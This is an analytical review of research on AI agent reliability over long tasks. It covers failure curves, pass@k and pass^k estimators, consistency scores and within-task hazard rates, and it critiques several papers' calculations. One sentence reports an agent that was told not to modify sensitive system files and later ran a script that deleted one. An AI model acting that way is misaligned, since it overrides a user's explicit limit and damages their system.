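Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, found sudden drops in performance on more varied tasks. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They define a task's length as the fewest actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted actions don't count. To lengthen a task, they insert necessary steps or combine several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs, mainly with GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

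Success usually held up at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions for web tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks. Success on robot tasks fell steeply almost from the start. This pattern is hard to explain if subtasks are identical and independent. It could come from rising error, or from added subtasks that are harder than the original ones. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because each longer set adds new tasks to the earlier ones.

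Wang, Bai and colleagues also used an AI model to classify the failures. It classified 72.5% as problems during execution, including poor plans, misread instructions and the accumulation of earlier mistakes, and the other 27.5% as limits of the agent's design, such as a full memory, false assumptions or forgotten constraints. In one example of forgetting, the user tells an agent not to modify sensitive system files, and the agent later runs a script that deletes one. Planning and memory failures became more prominent as tasks got longer, which suggests that long tasks add new kinds of difficulty as well as more steps. The categories are somewhat uncertain because, although the AI model agreed strongly with a human on 40 failed runs, two human experts agreed less well with each other.

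### A law with exceptions

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reaches a conclusion closer to p^n. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models, ranging from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. In three of the four tasks, the model follows a stream of instructions that update account balances, reassign a variable or edit a short string. In the fourth, it uses a tool to follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each node to reveal the next. Tasks had 2 to 32 steps, but the budget ran out before Mittal could test the longest chains.

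For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared three possible curves. A geometric curve, p^n, fitted best in 28. Most of the other eight showed a cliff, with nearly perfect accuracy up to a critical length. But a curve can fit better than two alternatives and still fit poorly. Even a perfect geometric curve wouldn't show that the steps were equally hard, because impossible steps scattered at random produce exactly the same curve, as the previous section explained.

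On the hidden chain, the strongest models' success rates fall faster than a constant failure rate per step would predict. Qwen2.5-72B completed every 4-step chain, 87% of 8-step chains and 13% of 16-step chains. At a constant rate, 87% at 8 steps implies 76% at 16. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 67% at 8 steps to zero at 16, where a constant rate implies 45%. The published percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each, but the drop for Qwen2.5-72B is hard to attribute to chance.

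One possible cause is that agents stopped following the required format. In 21% of all runs, the agent produced at least one turn that the software couldn't interpret as a valid action, and this became more common with length. Mittal also tested whether long text was the cause by giving models a shortened history. Success then fell more steeply with length, whereas *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that dropping old turns helped. In its running-sum task, the latest total contains everything the model needs, so deleting the rest does no harm. Mittal suggests that the shortened histories removed some of the model's own earlier reasoning.

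Mittal's evidence that errors become more frequent within a run is weaker. Average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and Mittal concludes that the hazard rises. But agents rarely recovered after an error. If they never recovered, step accuracy would equal the share of runs with no error yet, which falls even when the hazard is constant. A constant hazard that gave 58% in the first third would give only about 5% in the last. The observed decline therefore doesn't show a rising hazard. It is much smaller than a constant hazard would produce, probably because the average mixes strong and weak models and agents occasionally recovered.

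### The projection that doesn't match its formula

Mittal also projects success on longer tasks, using the geometric law with a mean per-step reliability of 0.61. This should give about 2% for an 8-step task (0.61⁸ ≈ 0.019), but the paper reports 42%, and the gap widens as tasks get longer.

A likely explanation is that Mittal calculated success separately for each combination of model and task, then averaged the results. To test whether this could explain the gap, suppose that per-step reliability is 1 for 24% of combinations, 0.96 for 17%, 0.90 for 13% and 0.195 for 46%. These values are invented, but their mean is 0.61. The table compares the results.

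| Steps | 0.61 raised to the number of steps | Mittal's projection | Average over the four invented groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.9% | 42% | 42% |
| 15 | 0.06% | 36% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 33% | 33% |
| 30 | less than one in a million | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | effectively zero | 24% | 24% |

Averaging over very unequal combinations can therefore explain all five projections. The previous section described the same effect for easy and hard tasks, and here it changes the answer for 8 steps by a factor of about 20.

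Mittal never describes such an average, so this explanation is unconfirmed. It also requires at least a fifth of the combinations to have a reliability of 0.96 or higher, because below that level a model would complete fewer than 2% of 100-step tasks and the average couldn't reach 24%. Mittal writes that no model was perfectly reliable on any non-trivial task, but the strongest models on the easiest tasks may count as trivial cases. Mittal has released the raw data, which could confirm this.

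If the explanation is right, the 42% doesn't describe a typical agent. In the invented example, nearly half of the combinations of model and task type almost never complete 8 steps, and a quarter always do. Someone who deploys one model for one kind of task needs the figure for that combination.

### Where failed runs go wrong

Other researchers look for the step that caused a real agent's run to fail. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failures on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each with three kinds of agent software. An AI model drafted the labels, and two people checked each run. In half of the failures, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. The median point after which no run recovered was around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came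 around step 16. Runs in the study, including successful ones, averaged about 35 steps.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also found early errors in their 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. In the 88 runs from one of their two collections, the fault entered a median of 18% of the way through. In 40 of those runs, it entered at the step that human annotators had previously marked as decisive. In another 37 it came earlier, often because an agent had already written a wrong assumption into its plan.

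In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in 486 failures on customer-service and software tasks. The critical error often came in the middle or later part of the run. They define this error as the earliest step at which a correct action, followed by correct work, would have turned the failure into a success. Agents in these tasks question a customer or explore a large codebase before making the important decisions.

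Differences in tasks and definitions probably explain much of the disagreement. In any case, early errors don't prove that early steps are harder. If an agent had a constant 9.4% chance of making a fatal error at each step, half of its runs would go wrong within 7 steps. The agent might then continue for another 30 steps without noticing, so the error would look early relative to the whole run. Testing whether risk changes requires calculating the hazard at each step, using successful runs as well as failed ones.

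Some failures don't begin with an agent's step. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the directing agent, and in 25 of those, the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent had written. The original annotators blamed one of the other agents for 21 of these 25 failures.

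Automated methods still often miss the step where a run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues asked six AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in each run. The best located it in 27% of software runs and 32% of command-line runs. Qi and colleagues' method, which traces whether the agent later repaired each error, found the critical step in 53% of customer-service failures but only 24% of the longer software failures. An evaluator who relies on an AI model to label steps could therefore be badly wrong about which steps are difficult.

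### How unequal are the steps?

These studies give good evidence that errors differ in their consequences. Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs from older collections, or 7.6 per run. Each run had one critical error. Agents later repaired 62% of the non-critical errors, and another 7% had no effect. Rahman and colleagues found that agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake, and that reasoning and planning errors were the most likely to start a failure. Invalid actions were more common but mostly followed from earlier errors. A raw count of wrong steps would therefore overweight mistakes that don't decide the outcome.

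The consequences of an error don't show how difficult the step was. If an agent makes a decisive error at step 7, a single run can't show whether it fails that step 90% of the time or 1% of the time. None of these studies estimates the distribution of step difficulty within a task or measures its tail. The closest evidence is Pushkin and Abbé's puzzle experiment, which shows that steps that look alike can differ enormously in difficulty, but a puzzle with known correct moves is very different from a software project.

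The numbers in this section are also a poor guide to current agents. Mittal's three commercial models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and inexpensive even when they were new, and a failure after 16 steps is weak evidence about agents that now work for hundreds. The runs Zhao and colleagues studied are closer to present use, but they come from 2025 models on fairly short tasks. The qualitative findings are more likely to apply to current agents. Accuracy can collapse suddenly, and agents often continue after a fatal error without noticing, but how often either happens needs to be measured again.

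Researchers could measure step difficulty directly by saving an agent's state before each step and restarting it many times from there. Restarting 100 times before each step of a 35-step task would take 3,500 attempts, and someone would have to judge whether each was right. Steps that fail half the time would be easy to find, but a step that fails once in a thousand attempts would have only about a 10% chance of failing at all during the test. It would be easier to start with Zhao and colleagues' data, in which 21 combinations of model and software attempted the same 89 tasks. If different agents made their decisive errors at the same part of a task, that would suggest that the part is hard in itself.

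## How much do repeated runs of the same task differ?

Suppose two agents both have a 50% success rate, but one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other has an even chance on each. The first agent succeeds four times in a row on 50% of the tasks and the second on only about 6%, which matters to someone who needs the same kind of invoice right every time. If someone can instead try four times and keep the best result, the first agent still solves 50% of the tasks, while the second solves about 94%.

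Evaluators can tell these agents apart only by running each task more than once. Real agents, like GPT-5 in METR's tests, fall between the two.

### Measuring success over several runs

Evaluators use three measures. Pass@1, the ordinary success rate, is the chance that a single run succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its runs are independent, the three values for that task are p, 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. The evaluator then averages each value over the tasks. Averaging p first and then raising the result to the power k would give 6% for both agents above.

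*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents at a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the one correct state and told the customer what they needed to know. Yao and colleagues argued that pass@k suits programming, where tests can pick out a working attempt, but that a customer-service agent has to be right every time.

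Since p is unknown, they estimate pass^k from the number of successes c in n runs of each task:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The ratio is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs and k = 4, there are 15 all-successful groups out of 70, so the estimate for that task is 21%. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged in the same way.

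A simpler estimate, (c/n)^k, is too high on average. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task and the evaluator runs each task four times, this formula gives an average estimate of 17% for the chance of four successes in a row, but the true chance is 6%. The formula with C(n, k) is correct on average, but its estimate for any single task is imprecise.

In the original tests, GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks in a single run but had a pass^8 below 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, and if every run had given identical results, it would have been 61%. GPT-4o therefore solved some tasks dependably and others only sometimes. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in its choice of words, but let the simulated customer vary. Much of the difference between runs may have come from how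 the customer phrased the request.

### How often runs agree

METR's data cover far more models and a wider range of task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian examined each set of repeated runs by one model on one task, across 26 models and 228 tasks. In 83% of the sets, every run had the same result. That figure would have been about 60% if success depended only on how long the task takes a human and the runs were otherwise independent.

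The 60% is high because many tasks are either very easy or very hard for a given model. An agent with a 99% chance of success on a task will pass all eight runs 92% of the time, while an agent with a 50% chance will get the same result in all eight less than 1% of the time. The extra agreement in METR's data shows that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for a given agent. Some of it may also come from the fitted curve, which Nguyen and Fithian found too simple for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

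Repeated runs agree more than the tasks' overall difficulty alone can explain. One model may be good at a task that a generally stronger model always fails. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this by letting one model's runs on the same task be correlated even after accounting for the task's difficulty. Their statistical model then gives less weight to sets with many runs, because repeated runs add less information than runs on new tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, eight runs of one task give as much information about an agent's average success as 1.8 runs of unrelated tasks.

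How often repeated runs agree has a large effect on the time horizon for repeated success. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon and the curve described in the first section has a single-run success rate of 84% on tasks of about 17 minutes. If its runs were independent given task length, it would have a 50% chance of four successes in a row on those tasks, so its horizon for four successes would be about 17 minutes. If it always got the same result on the same task, that horizon would still be two hours. The unanimity in METR's data implies a horizon between the two.

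*MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that people might delegate to an agent, shows a similar mixture. It tested 12 models on 396 tasks, with five versions of the surrounding software and three runs each, for 71,280 attempts. On average, 49.2% of runs succeeded. All three runs succeeded in 32.9% of cases, and at least one did in 65.6%. If every case had the same 49.2% chance of success per run, those figures would have been 12% and 87%. Part of the gap comes from combining strong and weak models, and easy and hard tasks.

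The average score can stay stable even when results on individual tasks vary a lot between runs. The overall success rate in *MultiVerse* changed by less than one percentage point from run to run, although about a third of the cases had mixed results. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran 32 scenarios five times each with GLM-5.1. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a 100-point scale, but the agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers chose a mid-range model because they expected its results to vary, so a stronger or weaker model would probably have mixed results on fewer than half of the scenarios.

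### Princeton's consistency score

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) included repeated runs in a broader test of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Princeton team ran each task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Such errors can distort measures of consistency, because a task with a wrong answer key looks like one the agent can never do.

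For each task, the team computes the share of successful runs, p̂, and scores the agent's outcome consistency as

(2p̂ − 1)²,

then averages over tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04.

An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in this calculation. As Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains, the old formula overestimated the variation among the five runs, so every task with mixed results scored below zero and the software rounded it up to zero. The old score was therefore the share of tasks with unanimous results, which is also a reasonable measure but isn't comparable with the corrected scores.

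The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but it averages 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three, because small samples are often lopsided by chance. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable either.

With five runs per task, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is five eighths of the difference between 1 and the consistency score. On Princeton's leaderboard, the three agents with accuracies of 79–80% have consistency scores between 0.81 and 0.87, so two runs of the same task disagree 8–12% of the time. An agent with 50% accuracy scores 0.55, so two runs disagree 28% of the time.

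A high consistency score doesn't mean an agent is dependable, because failing every time also counts as consistent. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, scores 0.80, almost the same as an agent with 79.1% accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. A simpler explanation for some of these cases is that small models fail the same tasks every time. Pass^k doesn't reward consistent failure because it counts only successes.

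The final version of the paper adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but their overall reliability improved much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Overall reliability here also includes how well an agent judges its own chance of success and how it copes with changed conditions, so this result is not about repeated runs alone. (The team reports its safety measures separately.)

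Repeating a task under identical conditions probably understates how much results vary in practice. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, and acknowledge that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Rewording an instruction also affected some models much more than others, so an agent may pass five times with one wording and fail with another that means the same.

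### Variation on longer tasks

If long tasks contain more uncertain steps, results might vary more from run to run as tasks get longer. *Beyond pass@1*, by Khanal, Tao and Zhou, seems to show this for strong models. It covers 396 tasks, which take humans from under 5 minutes to over two hours, with ten open-weight models and three runs per task. For each model, the researchers divided the variance in success on tasks longer than 30 minutes by the variance on shorter ones. The ratio was between 2.4 and 2.6 for the four strongest models and below 1.3 for the rest. The researchers consider a high ratio a sign of capability and recommend models that have one.

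But this variance is between tasks, not between runs of the same task. If an agent always succeeded at 80% of tasks and always failed the rest, its results would vary a great deal between tasks but not at all between runs. The ratio also follows almost entirely from the average success rates. When each result is a pass or a fail and the average success rate is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and small near 0% or 100%. The table applies this formula to five of the models.

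| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Ratio from p(1 − p) | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.4 | 2.60 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.4 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.3 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.3 | 0.26 |

The strong models have high ratios because their success rates fall from near 100% towards 50%. A model that succeeded on 95% of tasks at every length would be the better choice, but its ratio would be only about 1. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model, and it can't show whether runs of the same task become less alike as tasks get longer.

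Khanal and colleagues also looked for breakdowns within runs, in which an agent stops making coherent progress. For each stretch of five tool calls, they measured entropy, which is higher when the calls are spread more evenly over different tools. They counted a run as broken down when the entropy rose above 1.711 bits and was higher than it had been five steps earlier. By this measure, DeepSeek V3 broke down in 19% of runs on the longest tasks, typically around step 17, and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, around step 24. These were also two of the most successful models. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which they sometimes lose control of.

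The high breakdown rates in strong models may well reflect more varied work, because five calls exceed the threshold of 1.711 bits only if they use at least four different tools. An agent that searches the web, opens a page, reads a file, writes a file and runs a command would exceed it, though this may be sensible work. The measure would miss an agent stuck repeating one command, which has an entropy of zero. Khanal and colleagues propose that an agent should save its progress and restart when this signal appears, but that would help only if the signal identified real breakdowns.

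### When another attempt helps

Retrying helps only when a failure came from bad luck, so its benefit depends on how common such failures are. The *MultiVerse* figures give a success rate of 49% on the first attempt, 21% on the second after one failure, and 14% on the third after two failures. The rate falls because the cases that remain after each failure are harder on average, not because the agent gets worse. The same calculation for the three Princeton agents with accuracies around 80% gives a success rate of roughly 20–30% on a second attempt.

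*ORAgentBench* (2026) reports how much retries help at each level of difficulty. Its tasks come from operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things such as schedules and deliveries. The researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on each task. The last column shows what three attempts would achieve if every task in a group had the same chance of success.

| Difficulty | Tasks | One run | At least one of three | Prediction with equal chances |
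|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 39.6% | 56.3% | 78% |
| Medium | 41 | 28.5% | 43.9% | 63% |
| Hard | 34 | 13.7% | 32.4% | 36% |

Retries helped less than predicted on easy and medium tasks, which suggests that the agent consistently failed many of them. On hard tasks the result was close to the prediction, as it would be if the agent had a small chance of solving each one. But three runs are too few to establish this. If 40% of the hard tasks were impossible for the agent and it had a 23% chance on each of the others, three attempts would solve 33% of them, which fits the data just as well. With more attempts, the agent would eventually solve nearly all the hard tasks if it had a small chance on each, but no more than 60% if the other 40% were impossible.

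Pass@k is also optimistic about what retries achieve, because it assumes that someone can recognise the successful run. A programmer with good tests can do this, but if a customer-service agent sends a wrong refund, there may be nobody who notices, and a second attempt may send another refund. If nobody can tell a good result from a bad one, picking at random from three runs is no better than running the agent once.

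The reason runs differ also matters. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers three sources of variation: randomness in the model and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the plans an agent chooses. Suppose a manager asks for "last month's total" and the agent sometimes includes tax and sometimes doesn't. More attempts would eventually produce the number the manager wants, but it would be better for the manager to say whether to include tax.

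*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that an agent can produce but doesn't produce consistently, and further training could make these more frequent. Training may also enable an agent to do tasks that it previously failed every time, so pass@k does not limit what training can achieve.

### Runs that share a cause

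The formulas for pass@k and pass^k treat runs of the same task as independent. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, examine what happens when the runs share a hidden condition, such as the same prompt template or the difficulty of the task. Suppose the chance of success is p under a given condition, p varies between conditions, and the runs are independent once the condition is fixed. Then

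pass^k = average of p^k ≥ (average of p)^k.

By Jensen's inequality, pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − average of p)^k, as in the earlier comparison of easy and hard tasks. The two are equal only if p never varies or k is 1. Tran-Truong and Le therefore propose using the gap between pass^k and the success rate to the power k as a simple test for hidden differences in p.

For k = 2, the gap is exactly the variance of p, so two runs per task are enough to estimate how much success rates differ across tasks. The figures published in *MultiVerse* imply that two runs of the same task both succeed 38.3% of the time, while the square of the average success rate is 24.2%. The variance is therefore 0.141, or a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points. The maximum would be 50 points, if the agent either always or never succeeded on each task.

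A gap of this kind is unsurprising on a whole benchmark, because tasks nearly always differ in difficulty. The test is more informative when an evaluator applies it to one task under changing conditions. Suppose an agent passes all eight runs of a task on Monday and fails all eight on Tuesday because a website it relies on is down. Estimating pass^4 separately for each day and averaging gives 50%, far above the 6% that independent runs would give. Pooling all 16 runs gives 4% and hides the problem. The standard estimator can never give a positive gap for a single pool of runs on one task, so evaluators need to record when and how each run took place.

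Tran-Truong and Le tested their method only on simulated runs, but shared causes do occur in practice. In a pilot study for *Beyond pass@1*, three models on free plans reached their daily usage limits after the short tasks and before the long ones. This inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. Two other models were unavailable because their only provider lacked capacity. The researchers replaced all five before the main study but argued that users should count such outages as part of an agent's reliability.

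Runs can also affect one another directly. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that the standard estimators require earlier attempts to leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If an agent books the last seat on a flight in its first run, it can't book the same seat in the second. Its results would then be less alike than those of independent runs, and pass^k could fall below the success rate to the power k. Resetting the environment before each run prevents this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns that correlation between runs can also bias estimates of an agent's hazard from repeated runs.

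## Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

If an agent has worked for an hour without a fatal error, the next hour could be safer than the first because the agent has learned its way around the files and settled on a plan, or riskier because small mistakes have piled up. The answer affects how to extrapolate from short tasks to long ones, and whether to let an agent continue or give the rest of the work to a fresh one. Most arguments about this question use METR's data, which record whether an agent completed each task but not when it went wrong.

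### From a constant risk to a falling one

Ord's half-life model of 2025 treats the hazard as constant, so an agent with half-life h completes a task of length t with probability

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

The model explains why Kwa and colleagues found the 50% and 80% horizons doubling at almost the same rate, about every seven months. If the hazard halves every seven months, every horizon doubles over that time. Ord judged that the model's curve fitted METR's results roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, and he called for a formal comparison.

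Gus Hamilton made such a comparison in a blog post in January 2026. He used the Weibull curve, the standard next step up in survival analysis:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale, and the shape parameter k sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard at time t is (k/s) × (t/s)^(k−1), so doubling t multiplies it by 2^(k−1). The hazard is constant when k = 1, and the curve is then the same as Ord's. It falls when k is below 1, as it does for a batch of machines whose faulty units break early, and rises when k is above 1, as in ageing. The hazard two hours into a task is 24% lower than at one hour if k = 0.6, and twice as high if k = 2.

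Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model and about 0.37 for people. In his February 2026 post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and gave up his earlier hypothesis because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number can never fit worse. He noted that the models' values clustered around 0.6 and had changed little over the years. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout a task, but it fell in the same proportion as in older models.

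The table shows what these values of k imply for an agent or person with a given 50% horizon.

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A low k means more successes on very long tasks and more failures on short ones, so it is neither good nor bad in itself. Ord concluded that people would do better on very long tasks than an agent with the same 50% horizon, and that some important difference between people and agents remained.

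Hamilton was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A lower k would produce that pattern, but the model's estimated k was about the same as that of other agents. He suggested that the data for any one model were too noisy. He also found that METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, and the choice between them greatly changes the 99% horizons.

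The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because they all attempted the same tasks. Anything about those tasks that makes k appear low for one model would make it appear low for all of them.

### How unequal tasks imitate a falling risk

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent's hazard is 0.1 per hour on easy tasks and 1.0 per hour on hard ones, and neither rate changes as a task goes on. An evaluator who can't tell the two kinds apart sees only the average success rate at each length and calculates the hazard from that.

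| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.23 |
| 3 hours | 74% | 5% | 40% | 0.16 |

The pooled hazard falls from 0.55 to 0.16 in three hours, even though each task's hazard stays constant. At first, the two kinds of task are evenly mixed. By three hours, 94% of the successes are on easy tasks, so the pooled hazard is close to that of the easy tasks. A Weibull curve through the average success rates at one and three hours has k = 0.65, about the value Hamilton found for agents.

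Demographers have studied this effect for decades. *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979) models each person as having a frailty, a fixed multiplier on the risk of death that varies from person to person. Frail people tend to die first, which leaves a hardier group at older ages. Standard methods ignore these differences and so underestimate how quickly individuals age.

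Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, apply the same reasoning to released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. Each person's risk may decline, or the group might contain some people who have reformed and others who haven't, each with a constant risk. Vaupel and Yashin warn that mistaking a population's pattern for an individual's can lead to bad policy when an intervention works on individuals.

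There is an exact formula for the size of the effect. Vaupel and Zhang (2010), in *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts*, proved that at any moment, among those who have not yet failed,

change in the pooled hazard = average change in the individual hazards − variance of the individual hazards.

In the example above, each task's hazard is constant, and the variance of the hazards at the start is 0.45², or about 0.20. The pooled hazard therefore initially falls at about 0.20 per hour per hour. If every task's hazard were instead rising at 0.10 per hour per hour, the pooled hazard would still initially fall, at about 0.10 per hour per hour.

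Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that some tasks are plausibly easier than others per unit of time, which would make the overall hazard appear to decline even if it were constant within every task. He didn't return to the point when he changed his mind in 2026. In METR's data, the close agreement between repeated runs shows that tasks of the same length do differ in difficulty. Some of the decline that Hamilton measured must therefore come from mixing tasks of different difficulty, and the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

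### Why better curves would not settle it

Ruiqi Zhao, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026), shows how little the success curve reveals. Zhao gives each task its own frailty Z and writes an agent's chance of completing it as

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k).

The shape parameter k now describes how risk changes within a task, and the spread of Z describes how tasks differ from one another. Zhao assumes that Z has the same distribution at every task length.

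Fitting a Weibull curve to average success rates gives a shape for the whole collection of tasks, say 0.6. Zhao proves that any within-task shape k of 0.6 or more can produce exactly that curve, given a suitable distribution of Z. Hamilton's estimates therefore put a lower limit on k, and are compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. More tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these cases, because their curves are identical. In one simulation, each task had a constant hazard but the hazard varied widely between tasks, and the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53.

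METR's logistic curve has the same limitation, and its slope β is the lower limit on k. If an agent's 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, β is at most 1, and a constant or rising hazard could have produced the curve. Most of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested meet this condition. The curve itself points to a rising hazard only when the two horizons are closer together.

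### What a second run adds

Two runs of the same task share its frailty. If they are otherwise independent, the chance that both succeed (pass^2) is

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k),

which is also the chance of one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, two successes in a row on one-hour tasks are therefore exactly as common as single successes on two-hour tasks.

In the example above, both runs succeed on 82% of the easy one-hour tasks and 14% of the hard ones. The average is 48%, which matches the success rate on two-hour tasks. Suppose instead that all one-hour tasks were equally hard, and the same success curve came from a hazard that fell within each task. Each one-hour task would then have a 63.6% chance of success, and both runs would succeed only 40% of the time.

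An evaluator can thus plot pass^2 against task length and measure how far the single-run curve has to move to match it. If tasks have to be twice as long for the single-run success rate to fall to pass^2, the hazard is constant within tasks. If they have to be more than twice as long, the hazard falls, and if less, it rises. Close agreement between runs is therefore a sign of rising risk. It means that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, which alone would make the pooled hazard fall steeply. If the pooled hazard falls less steeply than that, risk within tasks must be rising to offset it.

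This test of whether the hazard rises or falls doesn't depend on the Weibull formula, but it does assume that runs are independent once the task is fixed and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. If runs have matching outcomes for a reason other than the task itself, such as a shared outage, the hazard will appear to rise more than it does.

### Is the first hour of a long task like a one-hour task?

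Each METR task has one length, so all these comparisons assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It could easily be false, because a longer task may come with a bigger codebase and more instructions, which make even the first steps harder.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of two-hour tasks. These scores are consistent with either a rising or a constant risk of failure within two-hour tasks. Under the prefix assumption, 80% of the agent's runs on two-hour tasks are still correct after an hour, and half of those then fail, so the risk rises from 20% in the first hour to 50% in the second. But two-hour tasks may instead be harder throughout, with about 63% of runs still correct after the first hour and 63% of those surviving the second. In that case, the risk is the same in both hours.

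Zhao proves that this problem affects every statistical method that uses only final outcomes. As long as each task's chance of success would fall if the task were made longer, an evaluator can draw a single survival curve through those chances and treat shorter tasks as the beginnings of longer ones, whether or not they are. Final outcomes can contradict the prefix assumption only in special cases, such as a higher success rate on longer tasks. Testing the assumption properly requires tasks that begin identically but have different lengths, with a checkpoint at a fixed point where the evaluator records whether a run is still correct.

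### The same steps at two lengths

Zhao built such tasks from simple arithmetic. The model receives a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the current value by the next number from one list and adds the next number from the other. All values stay between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic doesn't get harder. A 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem.

In a pilot experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems with reasoning on, eight times each at 24 steps and eight times each at 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter version and 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. It did worse on the longer version for 65 problems, better for 17 and the same for 18. In later experiments with new problems and other sampling settings, the gap was 9.5 to 14 percentage points. Zhao tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at 48 and 96 steps and found a gap of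 31.5 points. The prefix assumption was therefore false for both models on this task.

With Qwen3-8B, the extra errors came mostly near the end of the shared part. In one experiment, among runs that were correct through step 18, 1.8% went wrong in the next six steps when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

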